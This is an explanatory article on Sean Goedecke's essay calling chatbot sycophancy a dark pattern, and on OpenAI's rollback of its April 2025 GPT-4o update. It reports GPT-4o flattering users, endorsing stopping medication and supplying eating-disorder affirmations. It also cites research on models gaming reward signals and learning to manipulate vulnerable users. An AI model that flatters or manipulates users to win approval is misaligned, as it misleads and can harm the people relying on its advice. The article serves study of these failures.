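# Sean Goedecke's essay "Sycophancy is the first LLM 'dark pattern'" and OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

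## The April 2025 update and the essay's argument

*Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* is a short essay about flattery in AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which are built on large language models (LLMs). Sean Goedecke, an Australian software engineer, published it on his blog around 28 April 2025, a day before OpenAI first publicly explained the events the essay discusses. According to Smashing Magazine's *Person Of The Week* (2025), Goedecke works at GitHub on Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. He claims no inside knowledge of OpenAI.

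An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, prompted the essay. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model praised its users and agreed with them excessively. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted a case from Reddit in which a user proposed selling "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and, by the user's account, recommended putting $30,000 into it. In a test reported by Bloomberg and cited in DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests.

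Goedecke's explanation starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer takes a base model, which only continues text, and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of the model's responses and pick the one they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The chatbot then answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same final stage for GPT-4o, but with several weighted scores instead of one.

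"Dark pattern", the other term in the title, comes from interface design. Goedecke defines it as a user interface designed to trick people into doing things they would prefer not to do. His examples are subscriptions that take a click to start but a phone call to cancel, and drip pricing, where the quoted price gradually rises during checkout so that some people pay more than they meant to.

### From praise to dark pattern

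Goedecke first argues that sycophancy is harmful, because many people use ChatGPT for advice or as a kind of therapist, and a model that always takes their side will reinforce their mistakes. He mentions second-hand cases from Twitter in which ChatGPT agreed with users that they were prophets sent by God, or that they were right to stop taking their medication. His own, more modest observation is that GPT-4o flattered users without a jailbreak, a prompt built to defeat a model's safeguards. He found that it always answered 130 or 135 when asked to guess a user's IQ.

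Goedecke's argument that sycophancy is a dark pattern rests on a single claim, that constant validation causes people to spend more time talking to the model. He writes that this makes sycophancy "the same kind of thing" as the subscription trap.

That match is looser than it first looks. A person who cannot cancel a subscription knows what they wanted and can name what they lost. A flattered user may enjoy the conversation and never wish it shorter. For the comparison to hold, praise has to lengthen use, and users have to be people who would, on reflection, rather have spent the time elsewhere. Goedecke offers no measurement of the first point and comes to the second only later, through a comparison with video feeds. He could have made the case without mentioning time at all. In drip pricing the buyer acts on a wrong number, and a flattered user acts on a wrong appraisal. Had the Reddit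 user been serious about the gag gift, the thing they would have preferred not to do was lose $30,000. (Some commenters on the essay pressed a different point, whether a dark pattern has to be intended.)

### Training on approval and competing for votes

Goedecke describes RLHF as rewarding the model when a user clicks thumbs-up and punishing it when they click thumbs-down. Much of the behavior this produces is what anyone would want from a chatbot, such as answering the question asked. It also produces flattery, because flattery raises ratings too.

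The standard mathematics of reward models makes it easy to see why. The reward model gives each response a number *r*, and the developer fits those numbers so that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

comes as close as possible to the choices people actually made. Only the choices enter the formula, and the reasons for them do not. If raters pick the warmer of two equally accurate answers 55 times in 100, the warmer answer earns the higher score, and training moves the chatbot towards warmth. Repeated over many rounds, a slight taste for compliments can turn into a strong habit of paying them.

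Goedecke was partly wrong about the source of the ratings, and he later added a note saying so. A few days after the essay, OpenAI disclosed that it had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal with this update. Users had been mocking OpenAI's models for flattery for months before that, so the earlier flattery must have had another cause. The general mechanism still holds, since hired raters who compare answers are also expressing approval.

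Who rates the answers may matter a good deal, though. Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman as saying that sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts. A user who asks about their own business plan has a stake in hearing that it is brilliant, while a hired rater reading the same plan does not.

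The same condition holds on arena benchmarks, which Goedecke discusses next. On these sites, the best known of which is LM Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The votes produce a chess-style rating, which uses the same formula as the reward model with different constants. Goedecke claims that AI companies used to please users by accident, through RLHF, and now do it on purpose to climb these rankings.

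Tuning for chat does help a model's score there. Latent Space's *Please stop forcing Clippy on those who want Anton* puts the chat-tuned GPT-4o of 26 March 2025 at 1408 points and a standard version of the model at 1285. With a 123-point lead, a model wins about two votes in three. It is impossible to tell from the scores how much of the lead came from flattery, because the chat version was also newer and may have been better.

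In One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion*, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick describes a more telling case. Meta released one version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to the public and quietly entered different, private ones in LM Arena. When one tester asked for a riddle whose answer was 3.145, the private Maverick returned a long, emoji-filled reply that complimented the tester on the challenge and contained a riddle that made no sense. The tester preferred it to a dull but correct answer from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One vote on one prompt proves little alone. Meta's choice to enter a special version is better evidence for Goedecke, since it shows a company tailoring a model to the voters. Neither Mollick nor Latent Space shows that OpenAI shaped the April 25 update to win over those voters.

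### Memory and the Parakhin post

Goedecke calls ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries details from a user's earlier conversations into new ones, "the most immediate reason" for the sycophancy. He reasons that people mostly used ChatGPT to ask questions in 2022, but by 2025 were treating it as a conversation partner, and that a model with details about its users can make hurtful remarks about them. Few people would tolerate software that criticised their personality, he argues, so companies train their models not to do it.

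Goedecke's evidence is a post on X by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive. Parakhin recalled that when "we" were first shipping memory, the plan was to let users see and edit the profiles the system built of them. But people were "ridiculously sensitive" to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", and the team had to hide the profiles. The post ended, "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF." Goedecke called this "a shockingly upfront disclosure from an AI insider" and said it sounded right to him.

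However, Parakhin was an insider at Microsoft, not OpenAI. He led the teams working on Bing, among other products, before leaving in 2024 and becoming chief technology officer of Shopify, GeekWire reported. Willison quoted the post under the label "talking about Bing" and ended the quotation just before the sentence about RLHF. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves* treated the same thread as being about ChatGPT's memory feature. It also gave Parakhin's employer as Spotify, apparently a mistake for Shopify.

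The dates favour Willison's reading. In posts from August and September 2023, collected by Search Engine Roundtable, Parakhin was already promoting a forthcoming "memory" for Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. Microsoft announced the feature on 21 September under the name personalised answers, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat Personalized Answers* (2023) records. OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory about five months later. In its launch announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI told users that they could view and delete individual memories, which is hard to reconcile with a team that "had to hide it". Parakhin also wrote that he fought with "my team" over this until they showed him his own profile, and the team he ran was at Microsoft.

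ChatGPT did have something like a hidden profile of users by the time Parakhin posted. On 10 April 2025, two weeks before the update, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to all of a user's past chats. Willison (2025), in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, complained that ChatGPT now kept a long summary of him which he could not browse and prune as he had the older notes. He used a specially worded prompt to get it to print the summary, which covered his hobbies, his technical strengths and the share of his messages that counted as "bad interaction quality". This may be why readers recognised ChatGPT in the description. But it lends little support to The Decoder's interpretation, because Parakhin was recalling the first release of a memory feature, and ChatGPT's first release had let users see its memories.

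"This batch", in the final sentence of Parakhin's late April 2025 post, almost certainly refers to GPT-4o. He was probably combining a memory of Bing in 2023 with an inference about OpenAI in 2025. The inference may have been well informed, since he had worked closely with OpenAI, as Latent Space points out, though it adds that it was unclear how far he spoke for the company. In further posts that The Decoder quotes, he wrote that a model tuned for sycophancy stays sycophantic whether memory is on or off, and that keeping a separate, franker model is "too expensive". Both claims are plausible and would explain why people without the memory feature were flattered too, but they are general remarks about training. The original post is evidence only that a large company found its users were hurt by a candid profile. It cannot establish that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to flatter for that reason.

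OpenAI listed memory among the changes in the update. It said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Parakhin's claim was that memory gave the company a motive to train the model to flatter users, whereas in OpenAI's account a finished model draws on memory when it answers, which can make the answer more sycophantic.

Later experiments by Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), reported in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, bear on OpenAI's account. They collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 people, about 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without that material, and measured how often the answers found no fault with the user. Adding a short memory profile of the user raised such agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and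 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. The profiles produced no significant change in Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found a reason why stored memories might do this. They simulated conversations in which a user voices a mistaken belief and fed them to three commercial memory systems. They then counted how often a model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context. On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when given the whole earlier conversation and 41.2% of the time when given only the snippets saved by a system called Mem0. On science questions, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%. Memory systems compress conversations, and they tend to keep the user's opinion but drop the assistant's correction. These were add-on products, so the figures do not carry over to ChatGPT's own memory.

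Both results seem to conflict with Goedecke's premise that models with memory "would otherwise be much more critical of users". In these experiments, memory made most of the models more agreeable without extra training. A defender could answer that these models had all already gone through preference training, and that a model without it might behave differently. Goedecke tried something close to that test. He asked o3, an OpenAI model that had access to his memories and had supposedly escaped the sycophancy training, for honest criticism of his personality. Its criticisms were mainly about how he dealt with AI, for instance that he changed the subject abruptly. He "wasn't hugely impressed", and guessed that the answer would have been harsher if he had used ChatGPT as a therapist.

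### Clumsy flattery and the surviving incentive

Before the essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called GPT-4o's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" in a statement that Willison copied to his blog, and had promised fixes within the week. This did little to reassure Goedecke. He thought people were objecting to how badly GPT-4o flattered them rather than to sycophancy itself, and that its flattery was too obvious to be convincing, at least to "jaded AI-familiar engineers".

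Goedecke presents this as inference. Developers on Twitter are a small and unusual sample of an audience that OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put at 500 million people a week. He wrote that only OpenAI knew how everyone else felt, but he found it "at least plausible" that the average user loved being validated. OpenAI soon lent this some support when it disclosed that users who tried the new version before launch had seemed to like it. If Goedecke is right, the rollback removed one overdone attempt at sycophancy but not the reasons for making it, and the next attempt might be too skilful to cause a scandal. In a later post, he warned that more sophisticated sycophancy could even take the form of disagreement.

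The strength of the incentive depends on what companies want. The arena episode leaves little doubt that they want approval, but it is less clear that they want people's time. Lambert observes that long sessions cost OpenAI money, since every answer uses computing power, although he also thinks heavy use is ChatGPT's main advantage over its rivals. He had spoken to leading people who train model behaviour at several companies, and reports that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". They probably wouldn't have told him otherwise, but there is no particular reason to disbelieve them. However, OpenAI's checks before a launch include A/B tests, in which some users get a new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. It looks at usage patterns as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A company that chooses between versions this way can end up with the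 one that holds people longest, even if no trainer aimed for that.

To show where this leads, Goedecke points to the short-video feeds of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, whose recommendation systems pick each clip to keep a particular viewer watching. A person who came for one video can end up staying for an hour. He asks what would happen if a company tested, fine-tuned and reinforced a chatbot's personality to maximise the time people spend with it, but he does not accuse OpenAI of having done so. His closest existing example is Character.AI, a site for user-made chatbots, whose heaviest users he says spend more than ten hours a day in role play.

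The feed comparison supplies what the subscription comparison lacked, a familiar case of a product that gives people what they want in the moment at the expense of what they prefer on reflection. Plenty of people regret an hour of scrolling that they chose minute by minute. But a feed makes a separate selection for each viewer, whereas OpenAI was tuning, in Lambert's words, "a single, default model" for everybody. That kind of training can find the flattery that works on average, but tailoring it to one person would take something like memory. This gives the memory feature a larger part in Goedecke's worry than the Parakhin post could.

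The last step of Goedecke's argument is what he calls a vicious cycle. Suppose ChatGPT convinces a user that he is a genius. He publishes his "amazing, groundbreaking" blog post and readers ignore it, or he leaves a partner who does not understand him as well as the model seems to. Hurt, he goes back to the model for reassurance, and his next encounter with other people goes even worse. Goedecke compares this to the way door-to-door evangelists send out new converts, who meet rude strangers and retreat to the church. He expects video and audio to make the models more attractive still, once people can call up an ideal companion.

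This cycle is hypothetical; Goedecke describes it in the first person and the conditional, and cites nobody who has been through it. The doubtful step is the writer's return to ChatGPT. A writer whose post gets little attention might decide that the readers are fools and go back, but might instead decide that ChatGPT is a poor judge of blog posts, which would end the cycle.

Goedecke also imagines a model that deliberately sets its users up to fail so that they will come back. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could not easily teach a model to do this, because users rate a single response when they receive it, while the failure would bring them back days later in another conversation. Training would have to reward a longer-term outcome, such as return visits. Once the rollback was under way, OpenAI announced that it was revising its use of feedback to give heavy weight to "long-term user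 satisfaction". That could reward the behavior Goedecke imagines if a company measured satisfaction by return visits.

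## OpenAI's two post-mortems compared with the essay

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. In its *Model Release Notes* for 25 April, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had become better at science and maths problems and "more proactive", and that it had adjusted when GPT-4o saved memories. OpenAI watched the feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

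The system prompt may have been part of the problem. Willison believed that OpenAI had removed the line "Try to match the user's vibe", though the company had not confirmed it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as writing that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". But OpenAI withdrew the model as well as the prompt. It later wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that system prompts affect a model's answers less than changes in training do.

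In its first post-mortem, on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. It promised to refine its training, let more users test models before release and offer a choice of default personalities. Willison called the post "relatively thin" and found it more notable that OpenAI had published one at all. Goedecke read it as a corporate way of admitting that the company had leaned too far towards "a user liked this response". That is a fair reading, but OpenAI had not yet explained whether the feedback caused problems in training, in testing or in both. In its second post-mortem, on 2 May, OpenAI made clear that it had caused problems in both.

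### A new reward signal

Willison was much happier with the second post, which reminded him of a good post-mortem on a service outage. OpenAI explained in it that it had released five major updates to ChatGPT's GPT-4o since May 2024. For each update, staff test many small changes to the training process separately and then combine them in a single model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's responses on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the resulting model.

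The April 25 update combined changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not disclose what the primary signal measured or how much weight either signal carried. According to Georgetown Law, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used their feedback.

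Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a model would learn from single responses, rather than from pairs as a standard reward model does. It would also learn only from people who click, and Lambert has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. It is harder to guess why someone would press thumbs-up than why an annoyed user would press thumbs-down, but a compliment could easily be one reason.

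An invented example shows how a signal can lose influence when nobody has altered it. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs carry a share *w* of the total weight, the combined scores are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer wins once *w* exceeds one third, because the answers differ by 0.4 on thumbs and by only 0.2 on the primary signal. The example also shows how changes that pass their tests separately can fail together. If two changes each shift 20% of the weight to approval, the candid answer still wins by 0.74 to 0.66 with either one alone, but the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68 with both.

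Meta has run an experiment of this kind. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to a prediction of whether users would react with a heart emoji. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from Meta AI's users. Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one, while the average helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%. The chatbot also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The study did not measure sycophancy.

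Their results also suggest that Lambert overstates the danger when he writes that reinforcement learning with several rewards "will always hillclimb on the simplest one". Han and colleagues saw obvious reward hacking, meaning tricks that raise the score without improving the answer, at the higher weight but not at the lower one. If OpenAI's system behaved similarly, giving less weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have avoided the worst of the flattery.

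### How the update passed review

OpenAI said that before a launch it runs a model on fixed sets of test questions, has experienced staff talk to the model at length (which OpenAI calls "vibe checks"), tests the model's safety, and finally runs an A/B test on a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so a model could flatter an ordinary user who asked for an opinion on a business plan and still pass.

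OpenAI's launch process had no test that tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec already included a rule against it. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few subjective doubts. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

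Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the vibe checks. Lambert is more forgiving. He estimates that OpenAI looks at something like hundreds of signals before a release, and points out that researchers are trained to trust measurements over gut feelings. But even a researcher who trusts measurements had reason to discount the A/B test, because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward signal had just trained the model to improve. A good result would show that the training had worked, but it would be weak evidence that the training had been a good idea.

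Han and colleagues scored ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot with their heart-predicting model, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of live A/B tests. They recommend using such a model to decide on releases, but only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, because by itself it mainly captures positive tone.

Averages across users can also hide serious harm to a few of them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published five months before the update, describes training a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users in therapy-like conversations said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and some rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned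 to identify and encourage them while giving the others sensible advice. An A/B test that measured overall approval would have made this model look successful.

The vulnerable users in the experiment were fairly easy to spot because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, so the results are weak evidence of how often real training would produce such targeting. They are more useful as a warning about sycophancy tests, because Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse on standard sycophancy evaluations than before training. A sycophancy test would probably have caught the April 25 update, which flattered people indiscriminately, but might miss a model that flatters only the people who reward it.

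In its second post-mortem, OpenAI promised to add such tests, to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch even when the A/B results looked good, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to try a model early. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company had "changed how we use feedback", but did not explain how.

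At the end of July, Georgetown Law complained that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes. The GPT-5 system card, published a week later, was more specific. OpenAI had begun scoring responses for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal. In the invented example, this would add a third term that counts against the flattering answer. GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of test conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

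### The essay's claims against OpenAI's account

OpenAI's account supports Goedecke most clearly on the role of user approval. OpenAI conceded that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the problem. It also agreed with him about the stakes, saying that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that people had come to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" far more than a year earlier. Goedecke had observed much the same shift, from asking questions to having conversations.

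Goedecke, however, describes the whole process of turning a base model into a chatbot as training it to please, whereas OpenAI says that one part of the training pushed towards flattery and another part held it back. If OpenAI is right, a company that trains on approval can still limit sycophancy by giving enough weight to a good opposing signal. The GPT-5 figures also support this.

OpenAI gave Goedecke much less support on memory. It had no evidence that memory had a broad effect, and it did not mention the motive Goedecke took from the Parakhin post. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring because such an effect is hard to test for. Lambert explains that every user's memories are different, so OpenAI would have to invent test users covering the whole range of normal use, which he considers almost impossible.

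Neither OpenAI post mentions arena benchmarks. They may still have had an influence, but the posts don't support Goedecke's claim. The mechanism he had in mind may not require a public leaderboard. OpenAI's own A/B tests include side-by-side comparisons in which users choose the answer they prefer, much as visitors to LM Arena do, so flattery could help a model do well in both.

The essay's comparison with other dark patterns depends on engagement, but OpenAI did not admit to training GPT-4o to keep people talking. The closest it came was listing "usage patterns" among the things it looks at in an A/B test. Lambert paraphrases this as "engagement time", though OpenAI did not specify which patterns it meant or how much they counted in the decision to launch.

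### Why approval and engagement are different targets

Approval is a user's immediate liking of a response, while engagement is how much and how often someone uses the product. A quick, correct answer can get a thumbs-up and end the conversation, and an answer that leaves out the useful part can irritate people but keep them there. Approval is also easier to turn into a training score, because a thumbs-up applies to one response, whereas a return visit next week might be due to any of dozens of responses, or to none of them.

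In the Meta experiment, training a chatbot to earn hearts from users produced behavior that a company trying to lengthen conversations would be unlikely to choose. People often gave hearts to messages that closed a conversation warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Han and colleagues found that the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% at the lower weight on hearts and 2.8% at the higher one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not tried to leave. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, such as offers of further help.

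However, Han and colleagues also found that new users who gave hearts or thumbs-up to a larger share of responses on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. An increase of ten percentage points in the share given hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying, and the same increase for thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, after adjusting for factors such as how many prompts they had sent. This may simply mean that people who like a chatbot both praise it and return to it. It doesn't show that training for hearts brings people back, and Han and colleagues did not report whether their trained versions did.

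So evidence that OpenAI trained for approval does not show that it trained for engagement. It does not even show that the flattery made people talk for longer, which Goedecke assumes in his definition of the dark pattern. The OpenAI posts are equally consistent with a flattered user who spends an extra hour with ChatGPT and one who clicks thumbs-up and leaves.

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that its goal was not to hold people's attention and that less time in the product was often "a sign it worked". It said it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful, and that it hopes satisfied users will subscribe long term. OpenAI thus rejected time spent as a measure of success but kept return visits, which are also a form of engagement. People return to tools that comfort them as well as to tools that are useful, and a count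 of visits can't distinguish the two. OpenAI did not say that it uses return visits as a reward signal.

### Had OpenAI used thumbs data before?

After the second post, Goedecke wrote in a note added to his essay that OpenAI had not previously used ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings "at all" for reinforcement learning. Willison drew a similar conclusion more cautiously, writing that this "appears to be" the first time the ratings had influenced the model this way. He was surprised, because OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years.

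The first post-mortem makes Goedecke's version hard to accept as it stands. In it, OpenAI described its general practice in the present tense, saying it teaches its models by "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback". Even in the second post, the April changes were meant to "better incorporate user feedback", which suggests that OpenAI was already incorporating some. Older documents also support this reading. On its page about GPT-4, the 2023 model, OpenAI wrote that it had used "feedback submitted by ChatGPT users" to improve the model's behaviour. A release note from August 2024 mentioned experiments with "new research methods based on user feedback" for GPT-4o.

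These statements can all be true because developers can use ratings in many ways. They can collect well-rated answers as examples for fine-tuning, look through badly rated ones for faults to fix, or use ratings to choose between two finished models. None of these uses makes the rating a reward signal in reinforcement learning. The most likely reading is that the April 25 update was the first to use thumbs data as a separate reward signal. Goedecke claims more than OpenAI did when he writes "at all". If OpenAI had used ratings in other ways for earlier models, those ratings may also have contributed to the milder flattery that users were mocking before April.

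Thumbs ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt, so the new signal also gave users' judgement of answers to their own questions a bigger part in training. John Schulman suspected this arrangement of causing sycophancy. OpenAI then relied on A/B tests when it decided to launch, and the ratings and preferences in those tests also come from the person who wrote the prompt.

Having strangers rate the answers would also have drawbacks. Han and colleagues wanted to train on users' reactions because paid raters follow a company's guidelines and may not share ordinary people's priorities. The person who asked also knows best whether an answer solved their problem, even if a stranger would judge their business plan more fairly. In the post that Lambert quotes, Schulman called the choice between the two kinds of rater "important and understudied", but OpenAI did not discuss it in either post-mortem.

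## Responses on Hacker News and LessWrong, and whether a dark pattern needs intent

On Hacker News, some readers of the essay thought "dark pattern" was the wrong name for sycophancy because AI labs had not intended it and it had merely emerged from training. The source for this objection is a one-sentence summary that Goedecke later added to the essay, so it is hard to tell how many readers shared it or how well they defended it. The summary mentions GPT-5, so he wrote it in August 2025 or later. The Hacker News discussion may also have taken place some time after the essay was published. According to Refactoring English's *The Most Popular Blogs of Hacker News in 2025*, his three most successful posts of that year all flopped when first submitted and caught on at the second or third try, sometimes months later.

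Goedecke disagreed. He thinks dark patterns can be accidental. For example, if the unsubscribe button on his product AutoDeck breaks, "the user doesn't care whether it's deliberate or not". He also thinks sycophancy is "largely deliberate", because it helps AI labs do well on benchmarks and keep their users.

Goedecke's claim that the sycophancy is deliberate goes further than his evidence about OpenAI. The company rewarded answers that users liked, but it also had a written rule against flattery. Lambert's contacts in the industry had told him that they paid no attention to retention. Goedecke himself had taken a milder view in July 2025, when he described OpenAI as accidentally pulled along by its incentives.

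Hacker News users also complained to Goedecke about chatbots that end an answer with a teaser for something else they could do. He had noticed this too, and wrote that GPT-5 did it so often that there was a setting to turn it off. He found it less dark than sycophancy but "still kind of manipulative". Teasers fit his comparison with other dark patterns better than flattery does in one respect, because they plainly invite another message. They may also have a different origin. When Meta trained a chatbot to earn hearts, it asked about half as many follow-up questions, so training for approval alone probably doesn't explain the teasers.

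OpenAI's first post-mortem had its own Hacker News thread, which the mirror site frontpage reproduces. Users argued over whether subscriptions give a company the same interests as its users. One thought Facebook had served its users badly because they were not its customers, and expected a company funded by subscriptions and usage fees to do better. Another replied that such a company would want people to form a lasting bond with its product and find it hard to switch. Goedecke's example of a subscription that takes a phone call to cancel favours the reply, because it traps paying customers.

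Another user in the same thread wrote that they had enjoyed the update at first, but that their trust in the model soon "dropped sharply". They doubted that OpenAI wanted people to engage heavily for one session and then feel "grossed out a few sessions later". If many people reacted this way, crude flattery would cost a subscription business money, but the business would still have reason to try flattery that users would tolerate for longer.

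### LessWrong on the episode

LessWrong, a forum known for debating AI risk, discussed the GPT-4o episode rather than the essay. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI news, published a long critique there in May 2025. He thought OpenAI's second post-mortem was far better than its first, but that the company had learned too narrow a lesson, because adding a test for sycophancy would not catch the next fault that nobody had thought to test for. He wanted OpenAI to test for every rule in the Model Spec and make a serious effort to anticipate failures.

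Mowshowitz would also have given the expert testers a veto. If they feel that something is off but can't say what, he argued, the company should find out before it launches. OpenAI's new promise to let behaviour problems block a launch was close to what he wanted, though he was stunned that such problems couldn't block one before.

He was less satisfied about the thumbs data. OpenAI did not commit to stop using it as a reward signal, and he would have used it only for assessment. He expected trouble wherever the answer that suits most people is very different from the answer with the best results on average. Suppose a warmer answer is worth +1 to each of 99 users and −200 to one user, whom it encourages to stop taking medication. It gets 99 thumbs up, but its average effect is (99 − 200)/100, or about −1. The same arithmetic applies to A/B tests, as Mowshowitz recognised. Moving thumbs data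 from training to assessment would therefore help only if good ratings were not enough on their own to justify a launch.

Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, made a more sweeping argument, which Mowshowitz quoted. Shear wrote that fine-tuning on ideal answers teaches a model to imitate, and at worst the model copies the surface of a good answer without regard to its effect. Reinforcement learning teaches it to get results, and at worst it finds a shortcut to the reward. When the reward comes from solving maths problems, the shortcut is a technically correct answer that doesn't hold up, which Shear considered tolerable, but when the reward comes from users, the shortcut is to manipulate them. He concluded that developers should not train models on rewards from users at all.

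In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to pick out the few simulated users who rewarded harmful encouragement, which is the kind of thing Shear had in mind. But Meta's researchers saw no obvious reward hacking when they gave users' heart reactions a small weight, so a total ban may be stricter than necessary. It may also not be enough, since OpenAI's models already flattered people before the April 25 update.

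Mowshowitz and Shear both describe mistakes that a company could correct by testing more, listening to its testers or choosing a different reward. Goedecke worries that the company gains from flattery and will drift back to it even after correcting those mistakes. He would expect the later flattery to be good enough to avoid a scandal, while Mowshowitz would expect the next scandal to involve some other behaviour that nobody had tested for. Both diagnoses can be true, since a company can make these mistakes and also gain from flattery.

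An exchange on LessWrong after GPT-5's release came closer to Goedecke's position. In *Adam Newgas's Shortform*, Newgas quoted a Reddit commenter who contrasted sycophancy with quality and hoped that "they pick the right one". Someone replied that the choice hardly mattered, because Meta, xAI or a company building on open models would choose sycophancy anyway. This extends Goedecke's argument about incentives from one company to the whole market. Another reply pointed out that a sycophantic model need not be stupid, since it takes intelligence to work out what a particular user wants to hear.

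### Definitions with and without intent

The Hacker News objectors could have cited Goedecke's own definition of dark patterns as interfaces "designed to trick users", which excludes a button that is merely broken. His wording resembles that of Harry Brignull, who coined the term in 2010 and later defined a dark pattern as an interface "carefully crafted to trick users". *A Juridicidade e a Regulamentação dos Dark Patterns* (2023), a Portuguese-language study of the law on dark patterns, lists Brignull's definition among several. *DECEPTICON* (2025), which examines how dark patterns affect AI agents that use the web, uses a stricter definition that makes the intent to deceive or manipulate central and expressly excludes accidental poor design.

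The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz use a somewhat weaker standard. In a passage quoted in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), they write of designers who "knowingly confuse users" or manipulate them. A company can know that a screen confuses people and keep it because sales are good, without having planned the confusion.

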